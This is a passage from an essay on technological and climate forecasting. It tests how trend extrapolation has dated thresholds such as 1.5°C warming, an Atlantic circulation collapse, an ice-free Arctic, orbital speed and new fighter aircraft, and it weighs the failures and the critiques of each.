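In a 1988 study led by the NASA scientist James Hansen, the middle scenario projected too much warming but passed the second test, so the error was mostly in the assumed pollution. Hansen's team had thought this scenario was perhaps the most plausible. The lowest scenario failed both tests, but it assumed roughly constant forcing after 2000, and the ratio is unreliable when the assumed forcing differs so much from the actual forcing. The other two failures date from 1970 and 1971.

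Some of the successes were partly luck. Several models from the 1970s ignored the time the ocean takes to warm, which made them respond too strongly, but they also left out every pollutant except carbon dioxide. The two errors roughly cancelled, so the projected temperatures were about right. Two errors also cancelled in the 1999 chip roadmap's date for 130 nm.

Both tests measure change since a model's publication, so neither depends on the temperature in the 19th century, but a crossing date does. A model can therefore project the pace of warming correctly and still give a date that is wrong by years, because nobody knows exactly how much the world had already warmed when the projection began.

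### The crossing will take years to confirm

The world was 1.51°C warmer in 2024 than in 1850–1900, and 1.39°C warmer in 2025. El Niño and other natural swings can move a single year up to 0.2°C away from the long-term trend, so one year above 1.5°C does not mean that long-term warming has reached that level. Hausfather reports that in 2020 the World Meteorological Organization gave a one-in-four chance that at least one year would exceed 1.5°C by 2025, as 2024 did.

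Even a three-year average is too short to show when human-induced warming reaches 1.5°C. The average for 2023–2025 was 1.48°C, with a margin of error of 0.13°C, according to Argus Media's *Global warming set to exceed 1.5°C by 2030* (2026). A strong El Niño developed in 2026, and Britain's Met Office thinks it could make 2027 the hottest year on record. A record year could raise the multi-year average above 1.5°C before human-induced warming reaches that level.

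The Paris Agreement does not specify how to measure the crossing. In its 2021 assessment, the IPCC looked for the first 20-year period with average warming above 1.5°C, and Hausfather takes the middle of that period as the crossing date. If the crossing comes in 2030, the period is 2021 to 2040, so nobody can complete the calculation until a decade later. An average of the latest ten years needs no future data but lags behind the trend. For human-induced warming, that average was 1.24°C in 2025 and, at the current rate, will not pass 1.5°C until about 2035.

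In November 2025, the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) expected the world to exceed 1.5°C within the next decade, according to Live Science's *The world will speed past 1.5 C climate threshold* (2025). UNEP's *Limiting Overshoot*, released on 2 September 2026, shortened this to "in the next few years", as quoted in Argus Media's *World to exceed 1.5°C rise in ‘next few years’* (2026). It was the first UNEP report to call staying below the limit impossible rather than unlikely, according to Eos' *The world will overshoot 1.5C and must now remove carbon*. UNEP was referring to warming over several decades. Climate Centre's *UN urges faster action to set world on course* (2026) reports that warming would peak at 1.8°C even on an optimistic reading of governments' pledges. Under current policies, it would reach 2.6°C by 2100, according to Borenstein's *World to surpass 1.5-degree climate goal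 ‘in the next few years’* (2026).

Yearly estimates of human-induced warming can show a crossing sooner than a 20-year average can, but researchers keep revising them. Another upward revision like the 0.1°C correction to the 2017 estimate would move the crossing almost four years earlier, so researchers could find in 2030 that warming had passed 1.5°C in 2026.

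## Can a trend date a climate threshold whose position is unknown?

Governments chose the 1.5°C limit, so its position is known, but nobody knows how much warming or meltwater would make a major ocean current collapse. Some researchers have still estimated when a collapse would happen, using a change in the current's behaviour that should come before it.

### A system with two stable states

A tipping point is a level of stress beyond which a part of the climate system changes state and does not readily return. The system is like a ball in a valley, with a ridge on one side and a deeper valley beyond it. Gusts of wind push the ball around, but it rolls back to the bottom. If the landscape slowly tilts, the valley gets shallower and its lowest point moves towards the top of the ridge, until the two meet and the ball rolls into the deeper valley. Tilting the landscape back a little does not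 return the ball, because the ridge re-forms behind it.

The Atlantic meridional overturning circulation, or AMOC, may behave like this. It carries warm, salty surface water north, where the water cools, becomes dense enough to sink, and flows back south at depth. Fresh water from rain, rivers and melting ice makes the surface water less dense, so less of it sinks. The weaker current then brings less salt north, which weakens the sinking further. The oceanographer Henry Stommel showed in 1961 that such a circulation could have an "on" state and an "off" state. According to *Atlantic overturning*, it is unclear whether the AMOC can switch between them.

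The visible trend gives little warning of a flip. In the simplest model of a tipping point, called a fold, the distance between the ball's resting place and the point where the valley disappears is proportional to the square root of the stress still needed to reach the threshold. When the stress is halfway to the threshold, the resting place has moved only 29% of the way to that point, and at 90% of the stress it has moved 68%. The ball falls into the other valley only once the threshold is crossed, so no curve fitted to its earlier movement includes the fall.

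### How slower recovery can give a date

A ball in a shallow valley takes longer to roll back after each push, which researchers call critical slowing down. New pushes arrive before the ball has recovered from the old ones, so it strays further from the bottom and its position changes less from one moment to the next. In a series of measurements, this appears as a rise in variance (the size of the swings) and autocorrelation (the similarity between successive values).

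In principle, this gets around the unknown threshold. Nobody knows how much fresh water the AMOC can take, but at a fold the recovery rate is zero, whatever the amount. *Climate tipping as a noisy bifurcation* (2010) describes the resulting method, in which a forecaster extends the rise in autocorrelation to the date when it would reach one. In the fold model, the recovery rate follows two rules:

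(recovery rate)² is proportional to the stress left before tipping

variance = (noise strength)² / (2 × recovery rate)

If the stress grows by the same amount every year, the square of the recovery rate falls in a straight line, and the system tips when the line reaches zero.

Suppose a system has a recovery rate of 1 per year when the stress starts to grow, and 0.8 per year fifty years later. The square of the rate has fallen from 1 to 0.64, so at the same pace it reaches zero 139 years after the start. If the later rate were 0.85, it would reach zero after 180 years, and if it were 0.75, after 114. An error of about 6% in the later measurement therefore moves the date up to 41 years later or 25 years earlier.

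### An Atlantic collapse around mid-century

Peter and Susanne Ditlevsen applied this idea to the AMOC in *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation* (2023). Continuous measurements of the current began only in 2004, so the Ditlevsens used monthly sea-surface temperatures from 1870 to 2020 in the subpolar gyre, a region south of Greenland. They subtracted twice the global average change to remove the effect of global warming, and treated what was left as a "fingerprint" of the current's strength.

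The Ditlevsens fitted a fold model in which the stress is constant until 1924 and then increases linearly. They first estimated the tipping date from the variance and autocorrelation in 55-year windows, which gave 2057. In that fit, before 1924 a disturbance took about four months to shrink to roughly a third of its size, and by 2020 it took about seven. They then found the model settings that made the whole record most probable, which gave 2065. They also simulated 1,000 records from the fitted model and estimated a date from each, which gave a 95% range of 2037 to 2109.

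These are the corrected figures. The range publicized in 2023 was 2025 to 2095, as in the press release that Scimex reproduces in *The Atlantic Ocean current could collapse by 2050*. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen had given 2034 to 2128 in a preprint in April 2023. They later found that one step of their code partly used the previous month's position in the series instead of the current one. Fixing this moved the best estimate by eight years (Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen 2024, *CorrectionNatureCommunications2023*). The journal published an *Author Correction* in August 2025.

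The date is more sensitive to how the fingerprint removes global warming:

| Global average change subtracted | Best estimate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Once | 2123 | 2075–2288 |
| Twice (the Ditlevsens' choice) | 2065 | 2037–2109 |
| Three times | 2068 | 2037–2101 |

The Ditlevsens subtracted the global change twice because that best matched older estimates of the current's strength, of which there are only five, all from ship surveys between 1957 and 2004. In *Extrapolation from historical data cannot reliably predict the time of a potential AMOC collapse*, Morr, Ben-Yami and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with what they consider the correct seasonal adjustment and found that subtracting the global change once fits best. With one subtraction, the Ditlevsens' own best estimate is 2123, outside their main range.

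The Ditlevsens acknowledged that their range assumes the model is roughly right, and that they could not rule out a partial collapse. They also noted that a random push could tip the current before the calculated date. In their fitted model, this becomes a serious possibility about 20 years beforehand, when the average wait for such a push falls below 50 years.

### Other data gave dates thousands of years apart

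In *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components*, Ben-Yami, Morr and colleagues (2024) tested the Ditlevsens' method on 10,000 artificial records from a system with no tipping point, in which each random disturbance increasingly resembled the one before it. The method gave a collapse date every time, because it assumes that a tipping point exists and estimates only when the system will reach it.

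The Ditlevsens supported their model by showing that it fits the observations well, but Ben-Yami and colleagues found that this is weak evidence. They generated records with a different AMOC model that has a tipping point. The Ditlevsens' fold model fitted those records about as well as it fits the real data, but the dates it gave were still too early.

Few ships measured North Atlantic temperatures in the 19th century, so large gaps had to be filled in HadISST, the dataset the Ditlevsens used. The method pulls values towards the average where measurements are scarce, which makes the early swings look smaller than they were. As coverage improved, the recorded variance grew, just as it would if the current were losing stability.

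Ben-Yami and colleagues repeated the calculation with datasets whose compilers had filled the gaps differently. With the Ditlevsens' fingerprint, the date moved from the 2000s in HadISST to the 3000s in ERSSTv5. With other fingerprints, it went beyond 4700. A third dataset, HadCRUT5, comes in 200 versions that represent the uncertainty in the measurements. Their dates span several millennia, and for some fingerprints almost a quarter of the versions gave no collapse.

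No AMOC collapse has happened since measurements began, so the nearest substitute is to run the hindcast on a simulated one. In *Physics-based early warning signal shows that AMOC is on tipping course*, van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra (2024) made the AMOC collapse in a full climate model by adding fresh water. Ben-Yami and colleagues report that when researchers applied the Ditlevsens' method to 150-year stretches of that simulation, most stretches did not give an accurate date. One reason is that the real and simulated AMOC have natural swings lasting decades, while in the fitted model the effect of a disturbance fades within a few months. Such a swing can therefore produce a false sign of an approaching tipping point.

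A longer record would help, but it might have to cover centuries. *Early warning signals of Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation collapse* (Boulton, Allison and Lenton, 2014) found signals up to 250 years before a collapse in another climate model, after about 550 years of monitoring.

The method also requires the stress to keep growing linearly. The warming effect of carbon dioxide has grown roughly linearly since 1850, but Ben-Yami and colleagues point out that this would continue only in an extreme scenario of rapidly growing fossil fuel use. A change in emissions shifts the 1.5°C date, which is a few years away, by months, but it could shift a date 40 years away by decades.

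### What remains in dispute

The argument continued after the code was corrected. The 2026 paper by Morr and colleagues, whose authors include all four from the 2024 study, applies the corrected method to a plausible model that cannot tip and finds that the method still predicts a collapse in the near future. Their recalculated ranges for the AMOC run from 2042 to 5108 and from 2055 to 2512. They argue that scientists should not tell the public or policymakers that a collapse will happen in a specific period.

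Recalculating the range moved its start much less than its end. The Ditlevsens' range starts in 2037, and the two recalculated ranges start in 2042 and 2055. The criticism therefore removes the reason to expect a collapse by 2109, but it doesn't show that a collapse this century is unlikely.

In their correction, the Ditlevsens fixed the code but kept the model and the data. They had already partly answered the objections in their paper, where they accepted that the uncertainty is larger if other mechanisms are at work and argued that the AMOC is too important for people to ignore the signs. In 2023 the oceanographer Stefan Rahmstorf similarly considered the position of the tipping point very uncertain but thought the study added to evidence that it was much closer than scientists had believed a few years earlier.

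Ben-Yami and colleagues agree that the AMOC shows signs of losing stability, and find that the fall in its recovery rate remains significant after allowing for errors in the data. When they included the same errors in an estimate of the tipping date, the range ran from 2050 to infinity. But in June 2026, 61 experts who met to discuss the AMOC broadly agreed that statistical early-warning signals are "not yet fit for purpose" in the real world, partly because of false alarms (MacGilchrist, Frajka-Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Collapse of the Atlantic Ocean circulation*). They also broadly agreed that the current will weaken as the world warms, but not on whether it has already weakened.

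Climate models mostly show the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation (AMOC) weakening but not collapsing this century. The IPCC's 2021 assessment found no abrupt collapse before 2100 in any of the latest generation of models, though *Limited impact of Greenland meltwater on abruptness and reversibility of future Atlantic overturning changes* notes that the panel had less confidence in this finding than before. The models may make the AMOC too stable. A 2025 study led by Jonathan Baker of Britain's Met Office found that the AMOC weakened but survived even under extreme greenhouse gas levels and inflows of fresh water, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *A collapse of the AMOC in this century is unlikely* (2025). In *How will media report on this new AMOC study?*, Stefan Rahmstorf (2025) suggested that the study drew so much media interest because its title and the press releases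 from *Nature* and the Met Office were confusing.

Newer research suggests there may be no single threshold to find. *Predicting tipping points* (2026) points out that simulated collapses may be temporary responses rather than true switches between two stable states. Work from Utrecht University suggests that the AMOC may have no fixed level of warming at which it collapses, because the speed of warming also matters (SciTechDaily, *Scientists Just Found a Hidden Factor That Could Trigger an Atlantic Ocean Collapse*, 2026). If so, a forecaster cannot estimate the threshold and the trend separately, because a faster trend would also move the threshold.

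*Key drivers of large scale changes in North Atlantic atmospheric and oceanic circulations* cites an estimate that detecting a decline in the AMOC with 90% confidence takes 29 to 67 years of direct measurements. Counting from 2004, a decline would become detectable between 2033 and 2071. The end of that range is later than 2065, the Ditlevsens' best estimate for the collapse.

### Arctic summer ice had a known threshold

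Forecasters of Arctic sea ice knew the threshold. Scientists call the Arctic Ocean ice-free when ice covers less than 1 million square kilometres, rather than zero, because some ice along the coasts could last much longer than the rest. Summer ice had been shrinking for decades, and in 2007 it fell far below the previous record low.

In *The Future of Arctic Sea Ice* (2012), Wieslaw Maslowski of the US Naval Postgraduate School and colleagues extended the trend in ice volume. They estimated that the volume in autumn had fallen by about 1,120 cubic kilometres a year between 1996 and 2007, leaving less than 9,000. At that rate, summers would become nearly ice-free in 2016, give or take three years. They warned that this date was highly uncertain and at the early end of the possible range. The Cambridge physicist Peter Wadhams was less cautious, and predicted in 2012 that the summer ice would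 be gone by 2015 or 2016.

The ice reached a record low of about 3.4 million square kilometres in September 2012, which seemed to support these forecasts. That is still the summer record, according to Eos' *Arctic winter sea ice hits a record low again*. The minimum was a little over 4 million in 2016, four times the ice-free threshold, and 4.60 million in 2025 (NSIDC's *Arctic sea ice has reached minimum extent for 2025* (2025)). The 2025 minimum equalled that of 2008, according to NASA Earth Observatory's *Arctic Sea Ice Ties for 10th-Lowest on Record* (2025), although the forecasts had expected the ice to disappear between those years.

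The ice has not recovered either. NSIDC reports that the 19 lowest minimums in the 47-year satellite record all came in the last 19 years. The ice dropped to a lower level around 2007 and has since fluctuated around it.

Natural variability can explain both the fast decline and the pause. Winds and ocean currents can speed up or slow the loss of ice for a decade or more. The minimum also varies a lot from year to year. It rose by about 1.7 million square kilometres between 2012 and 2013, roughly as much as the long-term trend removes in 20 years. In 2025 Mark England and colleagues found no statistically significant decline in September ice over the previous two decades, and showed that climate models produce similar pauses fairly often even as greenhouse gases keep rising.

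This variability also limits how precisely anyone can date an ice-free summer. In 2016 Alexandra Jahn and colleagues ran one climate model many times with the same emissions and tiny differences in the starting weather. These differences alone made the date of the first ice-free September uncertain by about two decades. The IPCC concluded in 2021 that the Arctic will probably be practically ice-free in at least one September before 2050, whatever path emissions take. In a 2024 review, Jahn and colleagues put the earliest possible date in the 2020s or 2030s.

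The 2016 date failed because it relied on 12 years of data from a period of unusually fast decline. Satellite records of the ice's extent already went back to 1979, and a forecaster who used them would have seen a slower decline and had reason to give a much wider range. More years of observations can correct that kind of error, but AMOC forecasters would still have to assume that a tipping point exists and that the stress will keep growing steadily towards it, even if they had a perfect temperature record going back to 1870.

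## What did aviation's trend curves get right, and where did they fail?

Aviation forecasters knew that a craft needs about 17,400 miles per hour to stay in a low orbit, whereas nobody knows the threshold for a collapse of the Atlantic circulation. They plotted the speed records of horses, trains, aircraft and rockets and extended the curves to orbital speed.

The rocket engineer G. Harry Stine described the most famous of these curves in his 1961 essay *How to Think a Science Fiction Story*, published in Judith Merril's annual science fiction anthology. He wrote that members of the US Air Force Office of Scientific Research drew it in 1953 to convince people that spaceflight was coming and that the Air Force should act. The curve reached orbital speed in late 1957 and escape velocity, the speed needed to leave the Earth for good, shortly afterwards. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the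 first satellite, in October 1957, and its Luna 1 probe reached escape velocity in January 1959.

### A curve over many kinds of vehicle

Nobody could have predicted the 1957 date from the aircraft speed record alone. At the end of 1953 the official record was 755 mph, less than a twentieth of orbital speed. It had been rising by about 16 mph a year, according to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records*, and a straight line at that pace reaches orbital speed around the year 3000. Aircraft speeds had also roughly doubled every decade, and steady doubling from 755 mph gives 1999. Stine recalls that science fiction writers, who assumed this kind of exponential growth, generally expected spaceflight around 1975.

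The 1953 curve rose faster because it covered more than aircraft. Forecasters call it an envelope curve, which tracks the best performance over time across different technologies that serve the same function. Each type of vehicle improves quickly at first and then levels off near its practical limit. The overall curve keeps rising only if a new type takes over.

In Stine's figures, trains went from 10 mph in 1830 to 128 mph in 1905. The first aeroplane flew at only 30 mph in 1903, but aeroplanes reached 200 mph in the 1920s and 500 mph in the late 1930s. A new type of vehicle can therefore be slower than the old one for years before overtaking it, which gives forecasters a chance to predict the change.

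Some of the technology for reaching orbit existed by 1953, although The Technium's *Was Moore's Law Inevitable?* claims that none did. Germany's V-2 had flown at about 3,500 mph in 1944, and an American two-stage rocket reached about 5,150 mph in 1949. Continued growth at the same annual percentage rate would have reached orbital speed in the mid-1960s. Two points are too few to establish a trend, but they show that forecasting orbital speed in 1953 was a much smaller leap for someone who was following rockets.

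Ralph Lenz, an Air Force engineer, tried to formalize such forecasting in a 1959 MIT thesis, *A development of explicit methods in technological forecasting*, which was followed by an Air Force report in 1962. Aircraft speed was one of Lenz's main examples. By 1977 the envelope curve was a standard method. *Methods of Technological Forecasting*, Hetman's survey for NATO's aerospace research group, lists its main advantage as avoiding the levelling-off that limits any forecast about a single technology.

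That advantage depends on the assumption that a better type of machine will always arrive before the present one reaches its limits. Hetman also expected the envelope itself to level off eventually, and noticed that writers had been using the same few examples of the method for a decade.

### Did anyone really predict 1957?

Stine's account appeared more than three years after Sputnik. Someone who draws a curve after the answer is known can choose points and scales that lead to it, so the story needs evidence from before the launch.

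The later retellings do not reproduce a copy of the chart from before Sputnik. The Technium takes the story from the writer Damien Broderick, and Broderick (1997), in *STINE*, was discussing Stine's essay. Stine did have a good source, since Merril notes that he worked closely with Colonel William O. Davis, a former chief of the Air Force office in question. It is believable that the office drew a speed curve in 1953 that pointed to an early date for orbit, but we have only Stine's word that the date was late 1957.

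Stine does not seem to have relied on such a curve in early 1958, when he expected the first person in orbit nine years later. Merril's introduction to Stine's essay gives that forecast along with several others from the time:

| Forecast | First person in space | First space station | First person on the Moon |
|---|---|---|---|
| I. M. Levitt, planetarium director, soon after Sputnik | 1968 | 1980 | about 2000 |
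| *Look* magazine's pooled experts, start of 1958 | 1970–1980 | – | 1990s |
| Stine, around the start of 1958 | 1967 | 1970 | – |
| *Look* magazine's pooled experts, January 1960 | by end of 1961 | 1970 | 1967–1969 |
| What happened | April 1961 | 1971 | July 1969 |

Even after Sputnik, the experts' first forecasts were 6 to 19 years too late for a person in space and two or three decades too late for the Moon. Forecasts made two years later were nearly perfect. By then the United States had chosen its first astronauts, and both it and the Soviet Union were building the rockets, so *Look*'s experts could base their forecasts on existing programmes.

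As with the chip roadmaps, the people building the first satellites were working to a date. Scientists wanted a satellite for the International Geophysical Year, which began in July 1957, and the US government approved one in 1955. TIME reported that Homer Newell of the US Naval Research Laboratory told a conference the country could launch six to ten satellites in 1957–58. The Soviet Union was working to the same date, which helps explain why both countries reached orbit within four months of each other.

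Military missiles provided the speed. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so its range depends on its speed when its engines stop (Grace 2020, *Discontinuous progress in history*). Crossing the Atlantic requires roughly 8,000 mph. The first successful intercontinental missile, the Soviet R-7, flew in August 1957 at about 11,000 mph, and a version of it launched Sputnik two months later. The R-7 cut the time to deliver a weapon between Moscow and New York from about 14 hours to 24 minutes.

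On a chart of transatlantic delivery speeds, the missile appears as a jump equal to centuries of progress at the earlier rate. But Grace points out that someone watching rockets could have predicted this, because rocket speeds were growing faster than aircraft speeds, and any rocket with enough range had to be far faster than an aircraft. Passenger travel had made a similar jump in 1919. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for 16 years without affecting the Atlantic record, because none could fly the necessary distance of about 1,600 miles without stopping. The first one that could was about four times as fast as the best liner. In both cases the date of the jump depended on range, so forecasters needed to extend the trend in range.

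### Near-infinite speed by 1982

Stine extended the 1953 curve to its end and concluded that people would travel at "near-infinite speeds by 1982", adding that even this might be too conservative.

An exponential curve never becomes infinite, because each doubling takes the same time. Stine's curve bent upwards even on a logarithmic scale, so each doubling took less time than the one before. If speed doubles in ten years, then in five, then in two and a half, with each doubling taking half as long as the last, all the doublings fit into 20 years, and the curve is vertical at the end of that time.

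A simple formula with this property is

speed = constant / (years left before 1982)^k

Two points from Stine's account, 500 mph in about 1938 and orbital speed in 1957, give a k of about 6.3. With that value, the formula passes the speed of light in 1977 and reaches infinity in 1982. The fastest anyone had actually travelled by then was about 24,800 mph, which the Apollo 10 crew reached in 1969 on their return from the Moon.

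Stine knew that no existing machine could follow the curve, and took this as evidence that a major scientific breakthrough was coming within twenty years. He was relying on the envelope method's assumption, inferring the next type of vehicle from the curve alone. A forecaster could point to a rocket to support the prediction for 1957, but had no such vehicle to point to for 1982.

In the same essay, Stine applied this reasoning to other trends. He predicted that by 1981 one person would control as much energy as the Sun puts out, and that anyone born after 2000 would live forever, barring accidents. He thought all such curves would become vertical before 2000. Broderick calls them "totally bogus" because they join up four or five historical developments that have little to do with each other. He also mentions that Stine left out the wildest ones in a sequel published in 1986. The orbit date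 looks less impressive beside these failures, because a method that produces many bold dates will occasionally get one right, and people retell this one because it came true.

Shipbuilding offers an earlier example of what can happen near the end of such a curve. Grace found that the size of British warships grew ever faster until the 1860s, along a curve that would have become vertical late in that decade. In 1858 the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel launched the *Great Eastern*, which weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It was some 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of the steeper curve. The ship ran at a loss and never filled its holds, and nobody built a larger one for about forty years.

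Hetman's 1977 survey still included an envelope curve of speed that ran from trains and cars through aircraft and chemical rockets to nuclear rockets and, by the end of the century, interstellar spacecraft. The chemical rocket was the last new type on the curve to arrive on schedule. Engineers tested nuclear rocket engines on the ground, but none has propelled a spacecraft.

### The airspeed record stopped in 1976

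The official speed record for crewed aircraft rose slowly, then very fast, and then stopped. It stood at 822 mph in 1955. In March 1956 a British research aircraft, the Fairey Delta 2, reached 1,132 mph. AI Impacts counts this as 19 years of progress at once, because the record had been rising by 16 mph a year. Over the following decade it rose by 129 mph a year, to 2,070 mph in 1965. An American SR-71 spy plane raised it to 2,193 mph in July 1976, and nobody has beaten that.

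Part of the 1956 jump comes from the rules, because the official record covers only aircraft that take off under their own power. Rocket planes dropped from bombers had passed the speed of sound in 1947 and twice that speed in 1953, so engineers already knew aircraft could fly much faster than the record. A forecaster who included the rocket planes would have seen a smoother rise.

A chart in Hetman's survey shows what happened to forecasts based on the years of rapid growth. It fits an S-shaped curve to the speed of American combat aircraft, with orbital speed as the upper limit:

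speed = 17,400 / (1 + 140 × e^(−0.652t))

Here t is the number of decades since 1920. The formula gives about 1,540 mph for 1960, almost exactly the record at the time (1,526 mph). It then gives 3,800 mph for 1976, 9,900 mph for 2000 and 15,300 mph for 2026. The forecaster had included a limit set by physics, but aircraft reached other limits long before they came near it.

One of these was heat. Air that piles up against the front of an aircraft reaches a temperature, measured from absolute zero, of

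outside temperature × (1 + 0.2 × Mach number²)

where the Mach number is the speed as a multiple of the speed of sound. High up, the outside air is at about −56°C. The formula gives about 117°C at Mach 2, which aluminium alloys can stand. It gives almost 390°C at Mach 3.2, about the SR-71's top speed, which is why its builders made most of the airframe from titanium. At Mach 6 it gives 1,500°C, hot enough to melt most steels.

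Engineers have found ways around such temperatures for short flights. The X-15, a rocket plane dropped from a bomber, carried a pilot to 4,520 mph in 1967. The record has lasted mainly because few people needed a faster aircraft. Missiles could deliver weapons sooner, and satellites could photograph enemy territory without risking a crew. Rockets had replaced aeroplanes at the top of the speed curve, as the envelope method predicts, and this removed much of the reason to make aeroplanes faster.

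By 2017, the aircraft in service could no longer match the speed and altitude records set four decades earlier (Ammous, 2017, *Slowdown*). Forecasters were still trying to extend the speed trend eight years after the last record, when Murthy and Staib (1984) compared eight models for doing so in *Forecasting maximum speed of aeroplanes*.

### The supersonic airliners that never came

For decades, airliners had followed military aircraft to higher speeds after a delay. Hetman describes a forecasting method based on such delays, and a chart in the survey shows the speed of transport aircraft trailing that of combat aircraft. If the delay stays the same, forecasters can use the speed of current fighters to predict how fast future airliners will be.

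Trend curves seemed to work for supersonic flight. Test pilots passed Mach 2 in 1953, and Concorde, the Anglo-French airliner, began carrying passengers at that speed in January 1976. But airlines flew only 14 Concordes. The US Congress had ended funding for a faster American rival in 1971, and Concorde carried its last passengers in 2003.

Hetman had warned that forecasting one trend from another is justified only if the forecaster has studied why the second follows the first. Air forces paid for speed because a slower fighter could lose. Airlines wanted cheap seats, and benefited from military research only as long as faster aircraft were also cheaper to run. Jet engines made aircraft both faster and cheaper to run at speeds just below the speed of sound, but supersonic aircraft cost more to run because they burn much more fuel per passenger. Boom Supersonic's *Why hasn't airline travel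 gotten any faster since the 1960s?* attributes Concorde's poor economics to governments that set its requirements to compete in the Cold War, and adds that bans on supersonic flight over land ruined the case for a successor. Boom sells supersonic aircraft, so it has an interest in blaming politics, but the bans did rule out many of the busiest routes.

People kept forecasting a successor anyway. Broderick recalls that in 1973 the futurist F. M. Esfandiary expected aircraft to be able to reach any place on Earth in under forty minutes by the late 1980s. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Advanced High-Speed Aircraft* (1980) examined for Congress whether a second generation of supersonic airliners deserved more research money. White House reports in 1985 and 1987 called a long-range version "a great market-driven opportunity", according to the National Academies' *Aeronautical Technologies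 for the Twenty-First Century* (1992). NASA ran a research programme for such an aircraft through the 1990s and ended it in 1999 without producing one.

The World Economic Forum (2015) listed two more supersonic designs, a business jet from Aerion and a 35-seat aircraft from Lockheed Martin. It also reported that the US Air Force and the defence research agency DARPA planned a crewed hypersonic aircraft (Mach 5 or faster) by 2023. Aerion closed in 2021, Lockheed Martin never built its airliner, and the planned hypersonic aircraft had not appeared by the end of 2023.

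In January 2025 Boom's small test aircraft flew faster than sound, and that June President Trump ordered regulators to lift the American ban on supersonic flight over land. The Chinese manufacturer Comac has announced a supersonic airliner, the C949, according to MoneyWeek's *Supersonic travel*. But in 2026, fifty years after Concorde's first commercial flight, passengers still cannot buy a supersonic ticket.

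### Dating fighters from their specifications

The airspeed forecasts followed a single quantity. *Predicting U.S. Jet Fighter Aircraft Introductions from 1944 to 1982* (Inman, Anderson and Harmon, 2006) used a hindcast to test whether several qualities together could date a new aircraft. The hindcast drew on data from the 19 American jet fighters that had flown by the start of 1960. It then used the specifications of seven fighters that appeared over the next 22 years to estimate when each would first fly.

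The specifications were top speed, payload, the range of the aircraft's long-distance missiles, and the average flying time between failures. The first method, regression, finds the weighted sum of these four that best reproduces the first-flight dates of the 19 older fighters. In the fitted formula, an extra Mach 1 of top speed moves an aircraft's predicted first flight about seven years later, and an extra hour between failures moves it four years later.

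The newer method, TFDEA, compares each new fighter with the best combinations of earlier ones, without giving each quality a fixed weight, and measures by what factor the new fighter surpasses them. For instance, it compares the F-84 of 1946 with the F-80 of 1944, and because they are two years apart, the yearly rate is the square root of the improvement. The average of such rates up to 1959, worked out from the published forecasts, is about 6.9% a year. The F-15 was 3.3 times as good as comparable aircraft from around 1956. By the usual crossing-date formula, that improvement takes 18 years at 6.9% a year, which gives a forecast of 1974 for an aircraft that first flew in 1972.

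| Fighter | First flight | Regression forecast | TFDEA forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-4E | 1967 | 1959 | 1964 |
| F-14 | 1971 | 1963 | 1977 |
| F-5E | 1971 | 1976 | 1978 |
| F-15 | 1972 | 1968 | 1974 |
| F-16 | 1974 | 1968 | 1972 |
| F-18 | 1978 | 1972 | 1976 |
| F-20 | 1982 | 1975 | 1978 |

The forecasts were off by an average of about 6.5 years for regression and 3.7 years for TFDEA. The regression had fitted the older fighters well, with a typical error of about three years, so its error roughly doubled when it was used to forecast.

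Apart from the F-5E, the regression put the fighters in the right order but dated every one of them four to eight years too early, because it extrapolated the rapid improvement in fighters between 1944 and 1959. TFDEA was too early for four aircraft and too late for three, so its errors partly cancelled out. Its two worst dates, for the F-14 and the F-5E, were also the least certain, because the calculation had more than one equally good solution for them.

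Both methods dated the F-5E too late. Its designers had achieved good scores on all four measures by giving it a very short range, which neither method took into account. Inman and colleagues add that a model for later fighters would need a measure of stealth, which hardly mattered in 1960. A forecast based on a fixed list of measures will miss progress in anything not on the list.

The difference between the methods is probably not due to chance alone. The paper's text and table give different p-values, but recalculating from the published forecasts gives the table's figure, just under 0.01 for the difference in average errors. The comparison covers only seven aircraft, so it is weak evidence that TFDEA would be more accurate elsewhere.

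All seven fighters flew between 1960 and 1982. Guessing the middle year, 1971, for every one gives an average error of 3.7 years, the same as TFDEA's. This comparison is a little unfair to TFDEA, which did not use the end date, but an error of 3.7 years is less impressive in a window of only 22 years.

Having the specifications made the task much easier than real forecasting. An analyst in 1960 would not have known which qualities the Air Force and Navy would want in the 1970s, or how much of each. The analyst also would not have known which projects would survive, but the test includes only aircraft that flew, so a forecaster could not go wrong by predicting a date for one that was later cancelled. Engineers measure the time between failures once an aircraft is flying, so in 1960 it could only have been a target.

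The choice of measures also relied on some hindsight. The forecaster Joseph Martino had picked the four from 17 candidates in an earlier study that used all 26 fighters, including the seven that Inman and colleagues then tried to predict. The hindcast therefore tests only predictions of when a machine will appear, made by someone who already knows what it will be able to do and that it will be built.

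### Could a trend have dated the first flight?

Before 1903 the problem was the reverse, since people knew what a flying machine would be for but experts doubted that one could be built. The American astronomer Simon Newcomb argued in 1901 and again in 1903 that a practical flying machine would probably need a new discovery, such as a much stronger material, partly because a larger machine's weight grows faster than its wing area. Even Wilbur Wright told his brother Orville in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, but the brothers flew in December 1903.

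The obvious trend to extend would have been engine weight, because engines were getting lighter for the power they produced. To get a date from it, a forecaster also needs to know how light is light enough. The power an aeroplane needs in level flight is

weight × speed / (lift-to-drag ratio × propeller efficiency)

The Wrights' machine weighed about 745 pounds with its pilot and flew at around 30 mph. If its wings produced six times as much lift as drag and its propellers turned 75% of the engine's power into thrust, it needed about 13 horsepower, close to what its engine produced. With only four times as much lift as drag and 50% efficient propellers, it would have needed 30 horsepower. The threshold for engine power therefore depended on the quality of the wings and propellers, and the Wrights learned what was possible only by testing wing shapes in a wind tunnel in late 1901.

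Even a forecaster with the right number would probably have predicted flight too early. Hiram Maxim's huge steam-powered machine had enough power to lift off its test rails in England in 1894, but he had no good way of controlling it in the air. In 1903 Samuel Langley, head of the Smithsonian Institution, had an engine that produced about 52 horsepower and weighed little more than the Wrights' 12-horsepower one, but his aircraft fell into the Potomac River twice that autumn. The Wrights succeeded with a much worse engine because they had spent years learning to control gliders. A forecaster could have seen from engine weight that flight was becoming possible, which would have been enough to answer Newcomb, but no trend measured progress in control.

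### A forecast that people set out to defeat

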